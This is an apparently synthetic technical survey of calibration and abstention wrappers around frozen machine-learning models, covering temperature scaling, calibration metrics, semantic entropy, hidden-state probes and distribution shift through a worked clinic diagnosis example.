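# Calibration wrappers and abstention gates around a frozen predictor

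## The frozen predictor, the wrapper and how to judge them

A frozen predictor, or base model, is a trained machine-learning model whose weights (the numbers adjusted during training) stay fixed while people build other components around it. Organisations often run models this way because retraining is expensive or because a supplier lets customers send inputs and read outputs but not change the weights. The base model answers every input, including those it is likely to get wrong. A wrapper is any component outside the model that takes a confidence signal, a number that bears on the answer's reliability, and turns it into something a user can act on.

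Abstention and calibration are both older than the models they are now applied to. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates the study of classifiers that can abstain to 1970. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the checking of stated probabilities against outcomes to weather forecasting, decades earlier. The word "wrapper" has a narrower history. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) builds on an "uncertainty wrapper" framework, which encloses a model as a black box and estimates its uncertainty separately. The word also fits simpler devices, even a threshold in one line of code.

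### Four things a wrapper can add

For example, a clinic might run a frozen language model on messages in which patients describe their symptoms. For each message, the model picks the most likely of four causes: influenza, a cold, an allergy or something else. The clinic also has a calibration set of 1,000 past messages that were not used in training and for which a doctor later established the cause. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and 10 for a wrong answer.

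For one message, the model's output layer assigns 0.93 to influenza, 0.04 to a cold, 0.02 to an allergy and 0.01 to something else.

A wrapper can replace the 0.93 with a better probability. Suppose answers with confidence near 0.93 were right only 80% of the time on the calibration set. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number to the calibration set, might then lower the probability of influenza to 0.80 and spread the remaining 0.20 over the other causes.

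The wrapper can return a set of answers, such as {influenza, cold}. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the true cause at a chosen rate, for example 90%, provided that the calibration messages and new messages are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

The wrapper can abstain. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) for giving it and 1 for abstaining, so the answer should be given only when p exceeds 0.9. At the uncorrected probability of 0.93, the expected loss from answering is 0.7, so the clinic gives the answer. At the corrected probability of 0.80, the expected loss is 2, so the clinic should withhold it. Hendrickx and colleagues write the combined system as a function that returns either the predictor's answer h(x) or ∅ for rejection.

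The wrapper can also hand the message to a nurse or another model. Each has its own error rate and cost, so the decision depends on how well the nurse or other model would do on this message, as well as how well the frozen predictor would do.

### Calibration and ranking ability

The threshold of 0.9 is the right one only if a confidence of 0.9 goes with being right nine times in ten. That property is calibration: among answers with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at 0.8, of which 80 should be right, and write the condition as

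P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence in Ŷ.

A single case cannot show whether a predictor is calibrated. A dry day does not make a forecast of an 80% chance of rain wrong; checking such forecasts requires a long run of days. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that makes this check for 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so the forecaster's numbers in that band were somewhat too low. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison for every band, and points on its diagonal indicate calibration.

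Guo and colleagues' condition covers only the model's top answer. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that this is much weaker than full calibration, which also requires the probabilities on the other options to match their frequencies. Calibration also depends on the population of cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, call the requirement "local to a distribution". A confidence of 0.8 that is accurate for one clinic's patients may be badly off for another's.

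Ranking ability is how well a signal places correct answers above wrong ones. Only the order counts, so halving every confidence would not change it.

An example with ten messages shows how the two properties differ. Suppose the model got six right and four wrong, and three signals each assigned a confidence to the same ten answers.

| Answer | Outcome | Flat signal | Inflated signal | Graded signal |
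|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The flat signal is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, since it gives each one 0.60 and 60% are right, but it doesn't help in choosing which to withhold. The inflated signal scores every correct answer above every wrong one, but the answers it scores at 0.94 are all wrong. The graded signal is also calibrated (four of its five answers at 0.80 are right, and two of its five at 0.40), and it partly separates correct answers from wrong ones.

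Under the clinic's costs, a threshold of 0.9 leads to abstention on all ten answers with either the flat or the graded signal, for a total cost of 10. With the inflated signal, the same threshold releases every answer, and the four errors cost 40. Raising the threshold to 0.96 for the inflated signal would release the six correct answers and withhold the four errors, reducing the cost to 4. The inflated signal is therefore worth correcting, because it ranks the correct answers above the errors. No rule that uses only the confidence can separate them with the flat signal, because it must treat all ten answers alike.

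Selective prediction is how far abstaining on low-confidence cases lowers the error rate. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) adds it as a property to check separately from calibration and ranking, and notes that "each can fail without the others".

### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

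ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ of the n answers fall into bin m, accₘ is the fraction of them that are right and confₘ is their mean confidence. With ten bins of equal width, the inflated signal's answers all land in the top bin. Their mean confidence is 0.964, their accuracy 0.6 and the ECE 0.364. With twenty bins, 0.94 and 0.98 fall apart and the ECE becomes 0.388, because the slight underconfidence on the correct answers no longer cancels part of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. Neither the answers nor the confidences changed, which is a reason to ask how many bins stand behind any ECE. Grimbly uses 15 bins holding equal numbers of answers, since equal-width bins are biased when confidence is concentrated or the sample is small.

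A more serious weakness is that ECE can be zero even when every answer gets the same confidence. All the answers then fall into one bin, whose accuracy is the overall accuracy, so a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, use this to build a deliberately trivial method that measures accuracy on the calibration set and assigns that figure as the confidence of every later answer. On new cases the ECE is small rather than exactly zero, because the accuracy is an estimate. The method doesn't change the answers, so accuracy stays the same, and readers of a paper that reports only accuracy and ECE cannot tell that the confidence is constant.

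A good Brier score is harder to achieve. The score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the wrapper reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

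The score also splits into parts. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives a version for a signal that takes a limited number of values:

Brier = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² + (1/n) Σₖ nₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ),

where nₖ answers carry confidence pₖ and a fraction aₖ of them is right. The left-hand sum is calibration error. The right-hand sum, refinement, is small when the signal separates the answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. An older split due to Murphy, which Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use, takes refinement apart again into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the ten answers), and resolution is what the signal gains by sorting: 0 for the flat signal and 0.04 for the graded one.

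AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The graded signal orders 12 correctly, ties on 10 and reverses 2, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

| Signal | ECE, ten bins | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
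|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Inflated | 0.364 | 1.00 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0 |
| Graded | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |

ECE cannot distinguish the flat signal from the graded one, and AUROC is highest for the signal that cost the clinic 40. The Brier score ranks the three signals sensibly at a fixed threshold of 0.9, but it also improves when the questions are easier. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.95, even though a constant confidence cannot rank the answers. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same answers.

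All of the inflated signal's loss is calibration loss, which a wrapper can in principle remove by rewriting the numbers. Afrin and Shihab prove that a strictly increasing rewriting does not change AUROC. A wrapper of this kind can improve calibration, but it keeps the signal's ranking of the answers.

### Where confidence comes from

The easiest source to use is the base model's outputs. Output confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, such as the 0.93 on influenza, and is read from the model's output layer. A builder can also run the model several times with some randomness and count how often the runs agree.

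Confidence can instead come from a separate model, or from the input data alone. The clinic could train a small classifier to predict from the message whether the base model will be wrong, or it could measure how far a message lies from the ones used in training. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a "separated" design in which a filter checks the input before the predictor runs. The filter works with any predictor but shares no information with it. Builders typically use it only to catch unfamiliar inputs, so it would pass an ordinary message that fits a cold and influenza equally well.

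Internal confidence is an estimate of how likely the model is to be correct. A builder can get one by training a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, on the model's hidden states, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The builder can also ask the model how likely it is to be right. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a wrapper around a frozen predictor can use both. Training the model to express its confidence or to abstain changes the weights and therefore produces a different predictor. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to express its confidence.

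Output confidence is a borderline case. The base model computes it, so *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups token probabilities with hidden representations as internal signals. But it is a distribution over answers, not a statement about the model. Lin and colleagues point out that in free text it is only a distribution over ways of wording claims, not over the claims themselves. If the clinic's model wrote its answers out, "influenza", "flu" and "seasonal flu" would split the probability, and each could look doubtful even though the diagnosis was hardly in question. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) separates the two readings by using two prompts. It measures the probabilities of the option letters after one prompt, and uses the other to ask the model for its chance of answering correctly.

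Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, contrast two kinds of model of human confidence. In first-order models, one internal state drives both the choice and the confidence, while in second-order models a distinct but related state is used to judge the choice, much as one would judge somebody else's. In a first-order model of a two-way choice, confidence never drops below 0.5, because stronger evidence for the other option would have changed the choice. Output confidence has a similar floor. When the clinic's model picks the highest-scoring of four causes, that cause scores at least 0.25, however often the model is wrong on similar messages. A probe or a second model can return 0.05, but only testing can show whether it does so on the right messages.

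### What can change after fitting

A wrapper fitted on last year's messages reflects last year's conditions. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which a wrapper is fitted and those in which it is used, and types of shift differ in what changes. Here, x is the message and y is the true cause. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) set out the usual division in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* and warn that several kinds of shift can happen at once.

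Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. In medical imaging, the standard example is a new scanner. At the clinic, more elderly patients might start writing in and mention tiredness more often, but any given message would still have the same likely causes.

Under label shift, the frequencies of the answers, P(y), change, while the way each illness presents, P(x | y), does not. For example, influenza might rise from 10% of cases in summer to 40% in winter, with the mix of other causes unchanged. By Bayes' rule, a message that indicated influenza with probability 0.50 in summer would do so with probability 0.86 in winter, and a wrapper fitted in summer will understate that probability.

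The input-label relation P(y | x) can also change, which the literature calls concept shift. In an example from Dombrowski and colleagues, doctors might have labelled patchy patterns in chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which the cut-off for a positive label moves. If the clinic raises the temperature at which it counts a fever as influenza, the correct label for the same message can change.

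The serving configuration can change while the patients, illnesses and trained model stay the same. An engineer might store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantisation), or adjust the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. The message that produced 0.93 might then produce 0.97. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) separates this from shifts in the data because the change is in how the system turns an input into scores. Rewording the prompt, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) examines, can also change the scores. A monitor that checks only the incoming messages will miss these changes.

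## Choosing the signal the wrapper reads

A builder has to choose a confidence signal before fitting a wrapper to it, and the choice depends first on how much access they have to the model. Some providers return only text, while others also return token probabilities. A builder who runs the model themselves can also read its hidden states. Signals also differ in how many extra model calls and labelled examples they need, and in which errors they miss.

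### Distance from the training data

The signal with the fewest requirements uses only the input. The clinic could turn each training message into a vector, for example by counting words, and measure how far a new message is from its nearest neighbours. This method doesn't call the base model or assume anything about it, but it misses any error on a message that looks ordinary.

Builders often measure distance in the base model's own features instead, meaning the vector of numbers just before the output layer. A common choice is the (squared) Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

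d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) is the feature vector of input x, μ_c the average vector for class c and Σ the covariance of the features, so that directions in which they vary widely count for less. The distance is only as good as the features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. Nothing in training had required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The distance separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

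On familiar inputs, distance can be a weaker guide to error than the model's own output. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) froze a classifier that was 92.92% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked its test answers by several signals. Distance to the centre of the predicted class reached an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.923 for the top-class probability. The test covers only one training run on one dataset. Its distance measure also ignores correlations between features, so a better measure might narrow the gap.

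### Probability, margin and entropy

A classifier's output layer gives three signals in the same call as the answer, with no labels. All of them presuppose a distribution over answers, p₁ to p_K:

- top-class probability: the largest p_k
- margin: the largest p_k minus the second largest
- entropy: H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely.

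Top-class probability, margin and entropy can rank the same cases differently. Suppose the clinic's model gives influenza 0.50 on two messages, with the other three classes at 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 on the first and 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 on the second. The two have the same top-class probability. The first looks more doubtful by margin (0.02 against 0.33), but the second looks more doubtful by entropy (1.79 bits against 1.14). The difference may not matter much in practice, since entropy and top-class probability had almost identical AUROCs in Gogulapati's test.

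Written answers are harder to score. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one), and the probability of the whole answer is the product, so long answers score lower than short ones whether or not they are true. Many researchers average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this too, while conceding that it has little theoretical justification. Where the permitted answers form a known list, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the answer's probability by the total for the list:

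ĉ(y) = c(y) / Σ c(y′), summed over every permitted answer y′.

None of these signals can reveal a mistake that the model gives a high probability, and some training methods make such mistakes more common. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks and found that confidence clustered near zero and one. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which keeps shifting probability toward outputs that earn even slightly more reward. The models' average ECE ranged from 0.111 to 0.256, although their average AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.81. These averages include tasks where the models judged their own finished answers.

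### Agreement among repeated samples

If the model returns only text, a builder can ask it the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) scores each answer by the number of other answers that match it, returns the answer with the most matches and uses its count as the confidence. Ten samples take ten calls. If a language model judges the matches, comparing every pair takes 45 more calls, while comparing one main answer with the other nine takes only nine more.

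Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures disagreement in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question (they used ten).
2. Group answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question, and a language model or a smaller entailment model makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group c and compute SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c) over the groups.

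A builder without access to probabilities can estimate P(c) as the share of samples in the group, and this discrete version reportedly performs about as well.

Suppose the clinic's model answers in free text, and its ten samples for one message are "influenza" four times, "flu" twice, "seasonal flu" once, "a cold" twice and "an allergy" once. The doctor later finds that it was a cold. For simplicity, assume the model's probabilities equal these shares. The middle column of the table shows the calculations for this case. The right-hand column shows them for a case where all ten samples mean influenza, in three wordings.

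| Signal | Mixed answers | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | influenza 4, flu 2, seasonal flu 1, a cold 2, an allergy 1 | influenza 5, flu 3, seasonal flu 2 |
| Probability of the text "influenza" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The same, divided by the total for the four permitted labels | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Agreement in meaning | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Entropy over wordings | 2.12 bits | 1.49 bits |
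| Semantic entropy | 1.16 bits | 0 bits |

In the mixed case, grouping works as it should. It raises the confidence in influenza from 0.40 to 0.70, because it counts three wordings as one answer, and it preserves the real disagreement. With an agreement threshold of 0.9, the clinic would withhold the answer. If the model repeats the mistake, agreement is perfect and the clinic releases a wrong diagnosis. The only uncertainty left in that column comes from the choice of wording, which is unrelated to the illness.

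Semantic entropy works well on average. Over 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. But the grouping of answers can go wrong. In one example, a model's answers to a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes gave just the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

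Sampling can also reveal uncertainty that token probabilities miss. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which a small model's answer had a token entropy of zero, while five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. A single distribution could hardly produce both results, since a letter with nearly all the probability would come up almost every time. The sampling settings presumably differed from those used to compute the token entropy, and a builder who copies the method would have to copy the sampling settings too.

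### When the model repeats its mistake

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. They say it does not address errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limitation. They call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as that answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 for errors that varied between samples and 0.461 for self-consistent errors.

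The definition of self-consistent errors almost guarantees a figure near or below 0.5. If every error in the test has zero entropy, no correct answer can have lower entropy, so the best possible outcome is a tie. The frequency of these errors is more informative. Across nine models of increasing size, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

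Reasoning before answering may have a similar effect, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that it makes errors more consistent. In one of the paper's controls, shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement had been on an option's position rather than its content. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on hidden states.

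Low entropy can also have a harmless cause. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces both "I don't know" and well-known facts with low entropy. A wrapper that reads only entropy therefore cannot tell an answer from a refusal.

### A second model of correctness

Another option is to train a separate model to predict whether the base model's answer is right. The builder runs the base model on labelled questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the second model on the questions, answers and marks. In use it costs one call to the second model. It presupposes nothing about the base model, which need not produce probabilities or hold any sign of its own reliability. (Generalised correctness models extend the idea by learning from the records of several base models.)

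The second model misses errors that do not resemble those in its training examples, and it tends to miss those it would make itself. The overlap between two models' errors can be small. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore passed each question and answer through a second language model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.874 for a probe on the states of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.879 for a weighted average of the two scores.

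### Self-assessment and hidden-state probes

Using internal confidence requires a stronger assumption, that the model's hidden states or its replies about itself carry some information about whether its answer is right. The easiest way to look for this information is to ask the model. Xie and colleagues show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "Yes" by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". This needs one more call, which returns a single token, and no labels. The model can also be asked to state its confidence as a number, which works even where a supplier returns only text. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68 for the stated confidence of a Claude Sonnet and a Gemini model, respectively, on tasks that resemble the oversight of AI. Both methods miss an error if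 the model also rates the wrong answer as correct when asked about it.

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is a vector of hidden states, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the builder fits the weights w and the constant b on answers marked right or wrong. The model has already computed h, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a question. The obstacle is access, because most suppliers of frontier models, as Shi and colleagues note, do not expose the internals. The builder also decides when to read h. A probe that reads it before the answer begins can stop a doubtful answer early, but it gives the same score to every answer the model might sample. Probes miss errors whose hidden states look like those of correct answers, and they can lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question.

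Tan and colleagues ran several of these signals on the same errors. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Self-assessment | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe on the base model's hidden states | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model's states | 0.941 | 0.866 |

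Every signal does worse on self-consistent errors. The probes' performance drops the least, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors that agreement between samples does not.

### Adding a probe to entropy

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether a probe can make up for what entropy misses when a system has to keep its error rate low. They ran four small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B) on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA (clinical questions). Each model gave one main answer per question, which a language model marked right or wrong, and ten more samples to calculate semantic entropy. They used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing.

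They compared three entropy-based signals: the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, semantic entropy, and a probe that predicts from the hidden states whether semantic entropy will be high, which avoids sampling multiple answers. They then trained a correctness probe on the hidden states just before the answer begins, and combined its output with each entropy signal in turn in a two-input logistic regression.

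For Qwen on TriviaQA, many answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, and the correctness probe gave different scores to these answers. Semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.844, the probe alone 0.888, and the two together 0.910.

Such ties limit how low the error rate can go. Suppose 600 of the clinic's 1,000 calibration messages have a semantic entropy of zero, and the model is wrong on 90 of them. The strictest threshold that still releases any answers releases all 600, with a selective risk of 15%, and no threshold can reach 5%. Phillips and colleagues saw this pattern with Ministral on BioASQ, where using the entropy signals to bring the error rate to 15% or below meant withholding nearly every answer. Adding the probe made lower error rates possible. They also measured the average gap between target and actual error rates, over targets from 5% to 30%. In that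 test, the probe cut the gap from 0.187 to 0.070 for token log-probability, and from an already small 0.071 to 0.061 for semantic entropy.

The case for adding a probe is strongest when the entropy signal takes little compute. Combining the probe with token log-probability raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairs of model and question set. Combining it with semantic entropy raised AUROC in only 5 of 12, though it improved the overall trade-off between errors and answer rate in 7. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone beat the combination for both Llama (0.884 against 0.863) and Ministral (0.823 against 0.796). With about 150 test questions per pair, differences of this size could be due to chance. The claim in the paper's title holds for some models, and a builder would have to test their own model to find out whether it holds there.

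The table lists the resources each signal requires and the assumptions behind it. It leaves out the calibration set, which any wrapper needs to fit or check its output.

| Signal | Extra cost per question | Labels needed to build it | What it presupposes of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | a comparison with stored examples | none | nothing |
| Distance in the model's features | a comparison with class averages | the class of each stored example | features that set unfamiliar inputs apart |
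| Top probability, margin, entropy | none | none | a distribution over answers |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | about ten calls, plus comparisons | none | a distribution over answers, which the builder can sample |
| Separate correctness model | one call to the second model | answers marked right or wrong | nothing |
| Self-assessment | one short call | none | a trace of its own reliability in its replies |
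| Hidden-state probe | almost none | answers marked right or wrong | a trace of its own reliability in its hidden states |

### What a wrapper cannot add

As with the flat signal in the ten-message example, a wrapper has to treat answers with the same signal S alike. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show what this costs. Let R be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, C the chance of being right given S, and Q the chance given everything in the input X. The expected Brier score is then

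E[(S − R)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term is the calibration error, which a wrapper can remove by replacing S with C. The other two add up to refinement. One measures the information about correctness that X contained and S lost, and the other measures the uncertainty that would remain even with full use of X. In an example adapted from theirs, a model receives two kinds of message in equal numbers and is right on 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, and the signal is always 0.5. The calibration term is then 0, the lost-information term is 0.16 and the remaining-uncertainty term is 0.09.

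For the clinic's 600 messages with perfect agreement, a wrapper can map that agreement to an 85% chance of being right. This is below the 0.9 threshold, so the clinic withholds all 600 answers. Withholding them costs 600, whereas sending them would cost 900 because 90 are wrong. Correcting the level therefore saves 300, but it also means withholding 510 correct answers. A signal that identified the 90 errors would reduce the cost to 90, but it would have to come from something other than the agreement score.

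In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found the same limit on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but hardly changed how well abstention removed errors. It can reorder cases slightly because it uses the scores of all the classes, not just the top probability. Averaging five independently trained networks brought the largest improvement but required training and running all five.

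An extra input does not always improve the ranking. When Gogulapati added feature distance to a logistic regression on top-class probability and entropy, AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. An ideal combination could have ignored the distance, but this one was fitted on 1,000 images with only 76 errors, and logistic regression fits the probability of error, not the ranking. A builder should therefore compare a combined signal with its best single input on held-out answers before adding the extra one.

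## Turning scores into probabilities with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence, such as the clinic's 0.93 for influenza, with a single fitted number and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

### Fitting the temperature

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

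p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j/T).

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Logits of (4, 2, 1) give 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at T = 1, and 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140 at T = 2. The classes stay in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

1. Run the frozen predictor on the calibration set, and store each example's logits and true class y.
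2. For a candidate T, compute the log loss, which is the average of −log p_y(T).
3. Choose the T with the lowest log loss.
4. In use, divide each new input's logits by this T, keep the predicted class and report its new probability.

Suppose ten calibration examples all have logits (4, 2, 1), and the true class is the first in six of them, the second in three and the third in one. The log loss is 1.070 at T = 1, 0.914 at T = 2 and 0.957 at T = 4. It is lowest near T = 2.05, where the first class gets a probability of 0.622. This differs from the true frequency of 0.6 because adjusting T alone cannot match all three class frequencies exactly.

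The search is easy because the log loss is convex in 1/T. At the best T, the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities equals the average logit of the true classes (3.1 in this example). A builder who has only probabilities can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to 1. For the clinic's message, T = 1.5 turns 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 into 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. With a language model, the builder uses this T only to compute confidence and sets the temperature for sampling text separately.

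Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017, after finding that large image classifiers were much more overconfident than a small, older network. They linked the overconfidence to greater size and weaker regularisation. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training log loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss rose.

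A single temperature removed most of this overconfidence. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a T fitted on 5,000 images reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ECE fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. The method did not help on a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already low at 0.85% and rose to 0.91%.

### What one number cannot fix

A single temperature works well when the model is overconfident everywhere, but it fails when the model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Suppose a two-class model gives 0.95 on half its answers, of which 80% are right, and 0.60 on the other half, of which 70% are right. The best-fitting T is 1.94. It lowers 0.95 to 0.82, which is close to the true rate, but it also lowers 0.60 to 0.55, further from 0.70. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*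 (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) objects that the fitted T is usually above 1, so it reduces confidence on right and wrong answers alike. Also, no T can lower confidence in the predicted class below 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

Several related methods are more flexible. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve σ(az + b) to a single score z, which can be any confidence signal, including agreement among samples. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. In the two-class example, it would correctly map 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.70. But it can overfit when there are few labels. On the ten messages with the inflated signal, it would map 0.94 to 0 and 0.98 to 1, which implies complete certainty.

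Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so it could correct a model that is overconfident only about influenza. Matrix scaling also lets each class's new logit depend on all the old ones, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted these parameters on 5,000 images, the ECE of the 110-layer network rose from 16.53% to 25.49%. Vector scaling lowered it to 1.32%, but its multipliers came out nearly equal, so it did roughly the same thing as temperature scaling.

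The temperature can also vary with the input. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, trained a very small neural network to read an input's ten largest logits and output a T for that input. For one CIFAR-100 classifier, ECE fell from 12.96% to 3.64% with a single temperature and to 0.82% with this method. For a compact ImageNet classifier, a single temperature raised ECE from 2.98% to 5.91%, while the input-dependent version lowered it to 1.43%. A fit that minimises log loss doesn't have to improve ECE. Joy and colleagues predict T from the classifier's features instead. Their network learns to output a low T for inputs that resemble those the classifier gets right, and a high T for those it tends to get wrong.

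| Method | Numbers to fit, for K classes | Can the predicted class change? | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | no | true classes, relatively few |
| Platt scaling of the confidence | 2 | no | right/wrong marks, relatively few |
| Isotonic regression of the confidence | as many steps as the data support | no | right/wrong marks across the whole range of scores |
| Vector scaling | 2K | yes | true classes, with examples of each |
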